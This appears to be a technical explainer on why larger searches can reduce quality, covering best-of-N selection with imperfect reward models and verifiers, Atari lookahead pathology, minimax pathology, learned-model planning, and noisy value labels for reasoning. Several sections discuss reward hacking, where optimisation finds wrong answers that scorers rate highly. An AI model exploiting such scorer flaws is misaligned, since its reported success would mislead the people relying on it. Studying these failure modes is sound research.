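In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) obtained similar results for a program that accepts any response with a score above a threshold. Their model places no upper limit on quality, and both results assume that errors are independent of quality. If errors are heavy-tailed and very high quality is much rarer than very large errors, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of accepted responses back to that of all responses. If the tails of the errors are light enough, raising the threshold makes the average quality of accepted responses grow without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure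 stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are trained on preferences between responses to score them. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were approximately normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring strings found only modest gains, from strings that the chat model would almost never write. Kwa and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, though they measured scores, not errors. They also point out that errors are probably not independent of quality in practice.

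Gui and colleagues show that if any fixed share of a scorer's errors is heavy-tailed, the quality of best-of-N picks must eventually fall back to that of a random pick as N grows, even if the other errors are normally distributed. A smaller share only delays the fall, so a scorer with a few heavy-tailed errors can look safe up to a large N. Gui and colleagues also simulated errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tails are heavier when it has fewer degrees of freedom. With 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality, quality peaked at N = 12. At a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at N = 32 and fell less afterward. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, the largest value they tried. A scorer that is better on average can therefore be used with a larger N, but it isn't necessarily safe at every N.

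The last row of the table is a case of unequal error variance. If wrong solutions have larger errors than correct ones, the highest scores will mostly belong to wrong solutions, and best-of-N will do worse than a random pick as N grows. This doesn't require heavy tails. At a high score $s$, the logarithm of a normal density changes with $s^2/\sigma^2$, while a solution's quality contributes only a term proportional to $s$. At high enough scores, a difference in $\sigma$ therefore matters more than any difference in average score.

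In a simulation with larger errors for worse solutions and a correlation of 0.5, the average quality of the chosen solution peaked at N = 4. By N = 512, it had fallen by 1.94 standard deviations of quality and was below that of a random pick. At a correlation of 0.8, quality fell after N = 32, even though the scorer had a rank accuracy of 0.83 (a random ordering has 0.5).

### Competition between correct and wrong solutions

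Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study unequal error variance in more detail. They treat the scores of correct and wrong solutions to a problem as two distributions. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct solution beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Let $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ be the mean and standard deviation of the correct solutions' scores, and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ those of the wrong solutions' scores. If both distributions are normal, accuracy can follow four patterns, which Yano and colleagues call phases:

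| | Correct solutions' scores vary more ($\sigma_c > \sigma_w$) | Wrong solutions' scores vary more ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions score higher on average ($\mu_c > \mu_w$) | Steady improvement | Improvement, then decline |
| Wrong solutions score higher on average ($\mu_w > \mu_c$) | Decline, then improvement | Steady decline |

Accuracy rises when N goes from 1 to 2 if a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. For normally distributed scores, this requires $\mu_c > \mu_w$. When N is large, the standard deviations determine which group has the top score, because the highest of n scores is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. If wrong solutions have the larger $\sigma$, their top score grows faster and eventually overtakes that of the correct solutions. If the standard deviations are equal, the group with the higher mean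 has the higher top score.

Setting the two top scores equal gives an estimate of where the wrong solutions catch up:

$$\sqrt{2\log n^*} = g, \qquad g = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n^* = e^{g^2/2}.$$

Suppose correct solutions score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong solutions' scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, then $g = 1/0.3$ and $n^*$ is about 260. If their standard deviation is 1.5, then $g = 2$ and $n^* = e^2$, or about 7. The small increase from 1.3 to 1.5 is therefore enough to turn a safe search over 100 solutions into a harmful one.

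This leading-order estimate leaves out the share of solutions that are correct and uses an approximation that is poor for small n. Yano and colleagues describe $n^*$ as the scale at which the wrong solutions catch up, not as the exact best N, although the two agreed well in their simulations. With half of all solutions correct, calculating accuracy directly for the two examples above gives a best N of about 5 when $\sigma_w = 1.5$, close to the estimate of 7, but only about 15 when $\sigma_w = 1.3$. In the second example, accuracy falls from about 71% at the best N to about 64% by N = 260.

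The decline in this example comes from a falling $Q$, as the identity implies. If the mean score is 0 for wrong solutions and 1 for correct ones, and $\sigma_w = 1.3$, a solution with a score of 2.45 has a 73% chance of being correct. That chance drops to 42% at a score of 5 and 17% at a score of 6.

### Verifiers that accept or reject

Unit tests and many language-model judges do not rank solutions but only accept or reject them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out the result of returning a random solution from among those accepted. Let $p$ be the chance that a solution is correct, $\tau$ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct solution (the true-positive rate), and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one (the false-positive rate). A solution is correct and accepted with probability $a = \tau p$, and accepted at all with probability $s = a + f(1-p)$. The chance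 of returning a correct solution after N attempts at the same problem is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right).$$

The expression in parentheses is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one solution, and $a/s$ is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Only the chance of an acceptance depends on N, so more attempts never lower the success rate, but they cannot raise it above $a/s$.

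If $p = 0.2$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, then $a = 0.18$, $s = 0.26$ and the ceiling is about 69%. Success is 18% with one attempt, 48% with four and 66% with ten. After 20 attempts, coverage is almost 99%, but success is only about 69%. Raising the true-positive rate to 1 would lift the ceiling only to 71%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01 would lift it to 96%. The ceiling is much lower for difficult problems, because more of the solutions are wrong. With $p = 0.02$ and the original verifier, it is 16%.

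Returning the highest-scoring solution can be more or less accurate than choosing among all accepted solutions. Iyengar compared the two methods on public data. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, choosing the solution with the highest combined score from several verifiers gave 86–93% accuracy with 4 to 64 solutions, compared with about 81% for choosing among solutions that judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, choosing the highest score gave about 43% accuracy, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call per solution.

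Real verifiers can have high false-positive rates. A judge picked at random from eight language models accepted 93% of correct MATH-500 solutions, but also 51% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine such calls barely changed these rates, to 95.5% and 53%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and voting does not remove errors that the judges share. On GPQA, where the judges agreed less about wrong answers, nine calls improved success by up to 4.8 points.

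A stronger model can also make the problem worse, because its remaining mistakes can be harder for tests to catch. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the original unit tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o.

### Declines in experiments

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) was an early report that a larger search can reduce accuracy. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict which were correct. Choosing the solution that the verifier scored highest out of 100 improved results about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. With models of 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger search was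 more likely to find incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect more systematically with reward models. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters provided the "gold" scores, which served as the true quality. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then chose responses with the small models and checked their gold scores. As N increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, following

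$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}}.$$

The expression under the square root is the KL divergence, which measures how much the distribution of chosen responses differs from the policy's ordinary distribution. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model, and the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to N = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000, an increase that raises $d$ only from 2.4 to 3.2.

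Gao and colleagues pointed out that independent normal errors cannot produce such a decline. The small models' errors must therefore have heavier tails or depend on the response. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. Because the gold score comes from another learned model, the results show that a small model can diverge from a large one, but they don't directly show how often best-of-N chooses a wrong answer.

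Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much training data a larger search needs. In their mathematical model, responses have independent, normally distributed qualities, and the scorer learns from M comparisons between pairs. It knows nothing about responses outside these comparisons, so the improvement from choosing by score cannot exceed the expected advantage of the best relevant response among those it has compared. If $K$ is the KL divergence, the improvement grows roughly as

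$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

For best-of-N, $K$ is about $\log N - 1$, so the useful N grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. This formula explained 97–99% of the variation in results in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It describes where the improvement levels off, but does not predict how far quality falls afterward.

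Gui and colleagues looked for declines with newer reward models and known correct answers. They had a 7-billion-parameter language model write 256 solutions to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of grade-school problems. Four reward models scored the solutions. When the reward models received both the question and the solution, none showed a statistically supported decline up to N = 256. When they received only the solution, only Tulu-3 8B did. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at N = 256 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8). The solutions it scored in the top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average, compared with 5.4 points more often when it also received the question.

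Removing the question was probably not the whole cause of the drop. The solution-only test also changed the format by putting the solution in the user's message. When the researchers kept the usual user-assistant format and replaced the question with "Question omitted", the drop was only 0.8 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

The same group also examined public data for 13 reward models on five tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. The data contained 32 responses to each prompt from each of four language models. In 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, responses in the top eighth of the ranking were correct less often than average. All six were on MBPP+, the programming task. Accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at N = 2 and had fallen 5.9 points by N = 32. Three others did worse than a random pick from the start,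 with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

These three reward models ranked programs worse than chance overall, so their errors were not confined to the top of the ranking. The wrong programs with high scores were longer than other wrong programs and more likely to include documentation, which suggests that the reward models favored programs that looked polished. How often high-scoring programs were correct also depended on which language model wrote them. Programs from Llama 3 8B that Eurus scored highly were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average, while those from Claude 3 Haiku were correct 12.7 points less often.

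Declines supported by the evidence were therefore rare on these tasks, at least for N up to 32 in one test and 256 in the other. Cobbe and colleagues found a decline that began at N = 400, beyond the range of either test.

Yano and colleagues tested much larger values of N, using six reward models to score the 10,000 solutions per problem released by Brown and colleagues. For 71% of the problems, correct solutions had a higher average score but wrong ones had a larger variance. If scores are normally distributed, accuracy on such problems eventually falls as N grows. Overall accuracy still kept rising. With one 8-billion-parameter reward model, it rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192. Over the same range, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9% in the cases they identified as reward hacking, where a wrong solution gets a high score, but gains in other cases outweighed this.

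The variance condition is a poor guide to what happens at a practical N. The formula may place the turning point far beyond the number of solutions available, and many of the score distributions had shorter upper tails than a normal curve.

### Deciding when to stop

Both groups turned their analysis into a rule for limiting N. Gui and colleagues' rule requires a set of problems with known answers. It uses half of them to check whether the four highest-scoring of 32 solutions are correct less often than average. If so, it sets N to the value from 1 to 32 that gave the best accuracy on that half. Otherwise, it keeps N at 32. The other half provides a fair test of the chosen limit.

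On the six combinations where the top of the ranking was faulty, this limit improved accuracy by 9.2 points over always using 32 solutions. Across all 65 combinations, it improved accuracy by an average of 0.85 points. Ordinary rank accuracy was almost as good as the check of the top four at identifying which combinations would benefit, so a large hidden fault at the top of an otherwise good ranking was not the typical problem in these data.

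Yano and colleagues' rule can be applied without knowing the correct answers. After at least 32 solutions, the program fits two normal distributions to the scores so far. It treats the distribution with the higher mean as that of the correct solutions. If the other has a larger standard deviation, the program calculates $n^*$ and stops once it has generated that many solutions. Correct solutions did have the higher mean in 89% of problems. Where they don't, the program might stop just before accuracy would have recovered, but only 1.4% of problems met the conditions for this.

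With a planned N of 8,192 and the same 8-billion-parameter reward model, the rule reduced computation by 28% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged (39.4% instead of 39.5%). In the reward-hacking cases, it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, still well below the 15.7% at N = 32. With another reward model, it reduced computation by 32% and raised overall accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%. In these tests, the rule mainly reduced computation, since it recovered only part of the accuracy lost to high-scoring wrong solutions.

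## Why can searching deeper make a trained game-playing agent worse?

A best-of-N program scores finished solutions, while a game-playing program can use its value function to score positions it might reach several moves later. A deeper search evaluates more of these positions. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) found that this kind of search often lowered the game scores of well-trained agents, even with an exact simulator of the game.

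The agents were publicly available copies of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They had learned to play Atari games from 50 million frames and reached superhuman scores. Rainbow's network estimates $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ for every action in the current state, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Hallak and colleagues left the network unchanged and added an exhaustive search. At depth $d$, the program tries every sequence of $d$ actions in the simulator, adds up the discounted rewards, and uses the network to estimate the value of the state at the end. The score of a first action $a$ is the best total among the sequences that begin with it:

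$$\hat{Q}_d(s,a) = \max_{a_1,\dots,a_d}\Big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{d-1} r_{d-1} + \gamma^d\,\hat{Q}(s_d,a_d)\Big].$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first action, $r_1$ is the reward for the second, and so on, and $s_d$ is the state at the end of the path. The program takes whichever first action scores highest, then searches again from the next state. Depth 0 is the original agent. In a game with 18 actions, such as Frostbite, a search of depth 4 ends in 104,976 states. The researchers made this practical by advancing all branches at once on a graphics processor.

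The simulator supplied exact rewards and future states, so only the network's estimates at the end of each path could be wrong. Scores still fell in several games, sometimes to the level of random play. They fell most at depth 1, and the largest drop was in Frostbite.

### High estimates for unfamiliar states

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball from falling past it. In one frame that Hallak and colleagues examined, the ball is dropping and the best action is Left. In the current state, the network's estimate is highest for Left. But its estimates for the state that follows Left are lower than those for any other next state, so a search of depth 1 chooses Right.

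The trained agent mostly moves left in this situation, so the network's training data included many examples of the state after Left and few of the states after other moves. The network's low estimate for the state after Left is reasonable, because the agent is about to lose. Hallak and colleagues attribute the higher estimates for the other states to poor generalization. With little data about those states, the network predicts a value closer to the typical one, which is too high here.

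The agent's depth-1 search chose the same action as the agent in only 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite. Random choice would match the agent more often, in 25% of states in Breakout, which has four actions, and 5.6% in Frostbite.

The researchers also compared the Bellman errors of the agent's chosen action with those of the other actions. An action's Bellman error is the estimate after looking one step ahead minus the network's direct estimate, $r + \gamma \max_{a'}\hat{Q}(s',a') - \hat{Q}(s,a)$. Over 200 episodes, the average error was 1.5 times as large for the other actions in Breakout and twice as large in Frostbite. This is indirect evidence about the true errors, because two successive estimates can agree and both be wrong.

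### How larger errors become a bonus

Hallak and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model in which the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The errors have standard deviation $\sigma_o$ for final states that the search reaches through the agent's preferred first action, and a larger $\sigma_e$ for those it reaches through any other first action. Within each group, all final states have the same true value and all paths earn the same rewards. This is another case of unequal error variance, with larger errors on actions the agent rarely takes.

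With $A$ actions, $A^{d-1}$ paths begin with the agent's own action and $A^d - A^{d-1}$ begin with another. The search takes the highest estimate in each group, which biases both results upward. The table shows the average size of this bias for four actions, with $\sigma_o = 1$ and $\sigma_e = 1.5$.

| Depth | Paths through the agent's action | Paths through other actions | Bonus for the agent's action | Bonus for the best other action | Gap |
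|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 64 | 192 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

The other actions benefit from larger errors and more paths. At depth 1, the agent's own action leads to a single state, so it gets no bonus.

For large trees, the gap has a simple approximation. The highest of $n$ normal errors is about $\sigma(\sqrt{2\log n} - \tfrac12)$. Substituting $A^{d-1}$ paths for the agent's action and roughly $A^d$ for the others, and subtracting, gives

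$$B_e - B_o \approx \sqrt{2\log A}\,\big(\sigma_e\sqrt{d} - \sigma_o\sqrt{d-1}\big) - \frac{\sigma_e-\sigma_o}{2}.$$

A larger number of actions widens the gap, which fits the severe drop in Frostbite.

The search scores include the gap multiplied by $\gamma^d$. Hallak and colleagues point out that this factor eventually outweighs the gap's growth, so errors matter less in deep trees. But with a discount factor of 0.99, $\gamma^d\sqrt{d}$ keeps rising until a depth of about 50, so discounting probably doesn't explain why depth 1 did worse than depths 2 to 4. More likely, deeper searches found more real rewards, which the model treats as uninformative.

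The model also assumes that errors average zero, but in the Breakout example the estimates for unfamiliar states appear to be too high on average. Either zero-average errors or a general overestimate would favor actions the agent rarely takes, and the agreement figures cannot distinguish between these two causes.

### A penalty for leaving the familiar path

The correction subtracts $\gamma^d(B_e - B_o)$ from the score of every action except the agent's own choice. This penalty is the same for all of them, so the program departs from the agent's choice only if another action's uncorrected score is higher by more than the penalty. Under the model's assumptions, the agent's action has a higher expected corrected score than another action exactly when its true value is higher.

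The program needs estimates of $\sigma_o$ and $\sigma_e$, and it gets them from the Bellman errors at the top of the tree. If two estimates of the same quantity differ by $\delta$, their sample variance is $\delta^2/2$, so $\delta/\sqrt{2}$ can stand in for $\sigma$. With $\delta_o$ for the agent's action and $\delta_e$ for the average of the others, the penalty before discounting is

$$\sqrt{\log A}\,\big(\delta_e\sqrt{d} - \delta_o\sqrt{d-1}\big) - \frac{\delta_e-\delta_o}{\sqrt{8}}.$$

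With four actions, a depth of 2, $\delta_o = 0.2$ and $\delta_e = 0.3$, this is about 0.23. The search already computes these errors, so the correction adds almost no computation.

Corrected search beat Rainbow even at depth 1, and its scores rose with depth. At depth 4, they were more than double Rainbow's, and about five times as high in BeamRider. Corrected search also outscored plain search at every depth in every game except Asteroids, where plain search did just as well. Both searches used the same network and simulator, so this is good evidence that plain search had been choosing worse actions as well as overestimating their values.

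The researchers multiplied the penalty by a constant and tried a range of values for it, so the theory did not determine the penalty's final size. A constant of zero gives plain search, and a very large one gives the original agent. Corrected search beat both in most games, so picking the better of the two could not have produced the reported gains. But a new task would require tuning the constant again.

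### Why looking ahead usually helps

Search cannot make an agent worse if its value function is exact. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) explains that a policy that searches several steps ahead using the exact values of an existing policy is at least as good as that policy. Search also brings large gains with imperfect values. According to *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), AlphaZero plays much better with search than with its extensively trained network alone. The backgammon program TD-Gammon also improved when it played out positions before evaluating them.

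One reason is that the simulator gives exact rewards along each path. If an action scores points or loses a life within the tree, the search counts that result without relying on the network's estimate. A path that reaches the end of the game needs no estimate.

Discounting reduces the weight of the remaining estimate. Suppose no estimate differs from the optimal value by more than $\varepsilon$. A standard result, the Singh–Yee bound, limits the loss from choosing actions one step ahead to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Efroni and colleagues show that an $h$-step search makes the same choices as a one-step search whose values have already gone through $h-1$ rounds of exact lookahead. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by $\gamma$. Combining the two results gives

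$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma^h\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no state is worth more than 100. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 19.8 for a one-step search and 19.2 for a four-step search. Halving the bound takes 69 more steps of search, compared with 7 if $\gamma = 0.9$.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Singh–Yee bound as a worst case that is not tight in general, which helps reconcile the bound with the Atari results. The largest error, $\varepsilon$, may come from states that the trained agent never visits, so the agent can perform far better than the bound guarantees by staying in states where its estimates are accurate. If search leads the agent to other states, it loses this advantage, but the bound still holds.

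The bound also assumes a perfect simulator. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends the analysis to learned simulators and imperfect planners, with a separate term for each source of error. Looking $H$ steps ahead reduces the value function's term by a factor of $\gamma^H$ but does not reduce the term for the simulator's errors.

Monte Carlo tree search also limits overestimation by averaging the evaluations below a move instead of taking the highest. Among 100 independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest is about $2.5\sigma$ on average, while their mean is unbiased and has a standard deviation of $0.1\sigma$. The benefit is smaller in practice because related positions share errors and the program visits highly rated moves more often.

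Training with search helps too, because the agent then learns from the states its search leads it to. Hallak and colleagues trained DQN agents from scratch for two days, with uncorrected search choosing every action. At depth 4, the agents outscored DQN in all five games in the main comparison and Rainbow in four, relative to published results from a similar stage of training. In Asteroids, they scored 17,929, compared with 1,664 for DQN. They trained on about 1 million frames, whereas an agent without search could process 30 million in the same time. Part of the advantage comes from the simulator, which ordinary DQN and Rainbow do not use. Agents that searched to depth 1 did less well, scoring below DQN in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders.

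Efroni and colleagues recommend also using the values from the tree as training targets. They prove that each round of learning then reduces the largest error by a factor of $\gamma^h$, apart from any new estimation errors. Targets that ignore the tree's values can increase the error even when the search is exact. The theoretical advantage did not hold reliably in the Atari experiments, where the recommended targets improved results for 7 of 15 combinations of game and depth.

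### Pathology in two-player games

Dana Nau, Donald Beal and Judea Pearl had already analyzed artificial games in the early 1980s in which deeper minimax searches made worse decisions. This became known as game-tree pathology or lookahead pathology. Minimax passes value estimates up the game tree by assuming that the player will choose the move with the highest value and the opponent will choose the move with the lowest.

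Search can make evaluation errors more common. Suppose an evaluator misjudges 10% of positions independently, and a player has two moves that both lose. The player's position will look winning if the evaluator misjudges the position after either move, which happens 19% of the time. At the opponent's turns, minimax takes the minimum, which biases values downward, so it does not overestimate at every level.

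Real games usually lack the conditions for pathology. In the artificial games, the values of neighboring positions were independent, but in chess a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. *Research Re* (2024), a thesis on game-tree search, cites several studies in which deeper search was associated with better play, and warns that minimax works poorly when the values of a position and its successors are only weakly correlated. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, a paper from 1985, found that deeper search made play worse when the evaluator recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognized them at various levels. Exact information partway down the tree therefore helped, as exact rewards do in Atari.

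A later analysis by Nau and colleagues found that pathology was strongest in games with many moves per position, weak correlation between nearby positions, and evaluators that give only a few distinct scores. Nguyen and Ramanujan summarize this work in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) and show that averaging does not always prevent the problem. They built games in which every position is a win or a loss for the first player. A parameter called the critical rate sets the chance that a move other than the best one turns a win into a loss.

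Consider such a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1. One of the first player's moves wins and the other loses. The share of positions that are wins for the first player, at each level below these moves, is:

| Level below the starting position | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 69% | 66% |

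The difference halves with every level, so a search that spreads its visits evenly and averages the results gets worse at distinguishing the moves as the tree grows, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this happens if the search gives enough weight to exploring less-visited moves. In their experiments with imperfect evaluators and up to 100,000 iterations, more search led to worse decisions in every setting with a critical rate of 1. At 0.9, the problem was clearest with many moves per position and a lot of exploration, and at 0.5 it was almost absent. They estimate that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled had critical rates above 0.9, but they leave open whether the same decline occurs in real games.

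### Planning with learned models

A robot usually has no exact simulator, so its planner may rely on a learned one. TD-MPC2, a widely used method for simulated robots, learns a model of the environment, a policy network and a value function. Its planner tries short sequences of actions in the learned model and, for each one, adds the predicted rewards to the discounted value of the final state, much as in the Atari search.

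In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy network earned. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot and 231% too high for a trotting dog. For a humanoid with 61 controls, they were 746% too high in a sliding task and 2,159% too high in a running task.

TD-MPC2 uses its planner to collect training data, but its value function learns to predict how well the policy network would do by itself. If the value function overestimates a state that the policy network would enter and the planner avoids, the robot never visits that state and the error persists. Lin and colleagues added a term to the training objective that keeps the policy network close to the planner's past actions. This greatly reduced the overestimation in all four tasks and more than doubled the average return on a set of humanoid tasks. A version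 that only imitated the planner's actions did nearly as well on the two tasks where they tried it, so avoiding unfamiliar actions seems to account for much of the gain.

Whether a value function overestimates or underestimates returns depends on the policy used for comparison. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (BMPC, 2025) notes that TD-MPC2's policy network is weaker than its planner, so the values used at the end of the planner's search come from a worse policy than the one in use. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested value estimates on a simulated running dog controlled by BMPC. BMPC's value function slightly overestimated BMPC's returns, while TD-MPC2's underestimated them. The underestimates were much smaller when TD-MPC2 had trained with its planner than without it.

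*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) builds on the work of Lin and colleagues with a method called PL-MPC. The method keeps several value networks and lowers the value of a path's final state when the networks disagree about it, a penalty similar in purpose to the Atari correction. It also trains the value function on more observed rewards and gives more weight to actions from successful episodes. The table shows average returns on five humanoid tasks, with the standard deviation across training runs.

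| Task | TD-MPC2 | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | 210 ± 39 | 902 ± 24 | 910 ± 7 |
| Run | 196 ± 122 | 852 ± 8 | 658 ± 355 |
| Sit (hard) | 744 ± 165 | 821 ± 64 | 635 ± 233 |
| Hurdle | 86 ± 26 | 199 ± 13 | 466 ± 200 |
| Balance (hard) | 102 ± 17 | 98 ± 18 | 387 ± 255 |

PL-MPC averaged higher than TD-M(PC)² on 8 of the 13 humanoid tasks and lower on the other 5. Its largest gains varied greatly between training runs. Because PL-MPC makes three changes at once, these results do not show how much the penalty contributes.

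Few experiments test directly whether more planning causes a worse outcome from the same state. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, tested this in a simulated task where a program pushes a block to a target. The planner repeatedly adjusts its actions to reduce the predicted distance from the goal. Chen replayed the first ten commands exactly, then allowed 4, 8 or 12 adjustments at the next decision and 8 at every later one. The program succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases, respectively. In one case, the plan after 4 adjustments had a predicted distance of 19.7 and succeeded, while the plan after 8 had a predicted distance of 10.3 and failed. The extra adjustments never turned a failure into a success. But both of the added failures occurred in the same scene, so the experiment shows that the effect can happen, not how common it is.

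*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. It proves a more general result, that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, although a program can avoid a weaker form of them by planning only a limited distance ahead. A practical precaution is to search near familiar behavior, as the planner in *Back on Track* (2026) does by sampling its candidates around the action that the trained policy would take.

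### Search without rewards or discounting

Language-model reasoning usually has no rewards before the final answer and no discounting. With $r = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, the search score of a first step is the highest value estimate among the partial solutions that the search reaches from it. No exact rewards offset the errors in these estimates, and the errors have the same weight at every depth. Reasoning also has no opponent, so the search takes a maximum at every level.

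The Singh–Yee bound is useless here because its denominator is zero. For a single choice, if every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the chosen partial solution is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one in the tree. The loss reaches $2\varepsilon$ when the chosen one is overestimated by $\varepsilon$ and the best one is underestimated by $\varepsilon$. This bound does not shrink as the search goes deeper, but the search takes the maximum over more estimates. Searching deeper therefore reduces the possible loss only if the value model is more accurate on longer partial solutions. An exact check of the final answer would restore some of the advantage that games have, but for most questions the program has only another estimate.

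Language models have one advantage here because they sample their next steps from their own policy, whereas the Atari search tried every action, including those the agent almost never took. A step that the policy writes 1% of the time has a 4% chance of appearing among 4 samples, but a 63% chance among 100. A small search therefore stays mostly on text similar to the value model's training data, while a large one is more likely to include steps that were rare in that data.

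## Why are value estimates of unfinished reasoning wrong?

Some of a value model's errors come from its training labels, which only approximate a policy's chance of success. Others appear during search, when the model rates text unlike its training data.

### Four kinds of training label

People can judge each step of a solution, as they did in the study by Lightman and colleagues. All the solutions they labeled came from a single language model. According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), only about 5% of the data came from randomly chosen solutions. For the rest, the researchers used their current process reward model (PRM) to rank several solutions to each problem, then gave the labelers the wrong solutions that ranked highest.

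Human labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd (Wang et al.) gets its labels by Monte Carlo estimation. A language model, called the completer, finishes each partial solution several times. The completer can differ from both the model that wrote the solution and the model that the scorer will later guide.

Yu and colleagues use outcome supervision, which labels each partial solution by the final outcome of the solution it came from. This amounts to Monte Carlo estimation with one completion per partial solution, where that completion is the rest of the original solution.

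The fourth method is bootstrapping, as in Q-learning. In *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, Mendes and Ritter (2025) label a state with the highest of the model's own ratings of the next states, multiplied by a discount factor. The label includes no outside reward, so nothing corrects the maximization bias. One round of training still raised success on a web-shopping task from 26.4% to 36.6%. Further rounds did not help, which they attribute to the difficulty of predicting more than one step ahead. *QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also passes the highest value up a tree, but it starts from real rewards at the ends of the paths, so the network's own errors don't enter the labels. However, each label reflects the best result in the tree, which is usually better than the policy's average result.

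### Noise from too few completions

If the completer succeeds from a partial solution with probability $p$, the share of correct answers among $n$ completions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a step's true success rate is 0.3, a label estimated from 8 completions has a standard error of about 0.16. The label will be 0.5 or higher 19% of the time, and 0 about 6% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 84 completions per step. Zhang and colleagues call estimates from 8 completions crude, but they doubt that more would be worth the extra computation.

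On average, this noise neither raises nor lowers the labels, and training on many similar partial solutions removes much of it. It does more harm if a program uses the raw labels as scores. For example, if 16 candidate steps all have a true success rate of 0.3 and the program finishes each one 8 times, the highest share of correct answers will average 0.60. A value model can also learn some of the noise. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that such models quickly overfit noisy labels.

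The hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds, so it is the maximum of the individual results. Like other maxima, it is biased upward, which makes it too high on average as an estimate of the success rate. The table shows its average value with 8 completions.

| True success rate | Average soft label | Average hard label | Overestimate from hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
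| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

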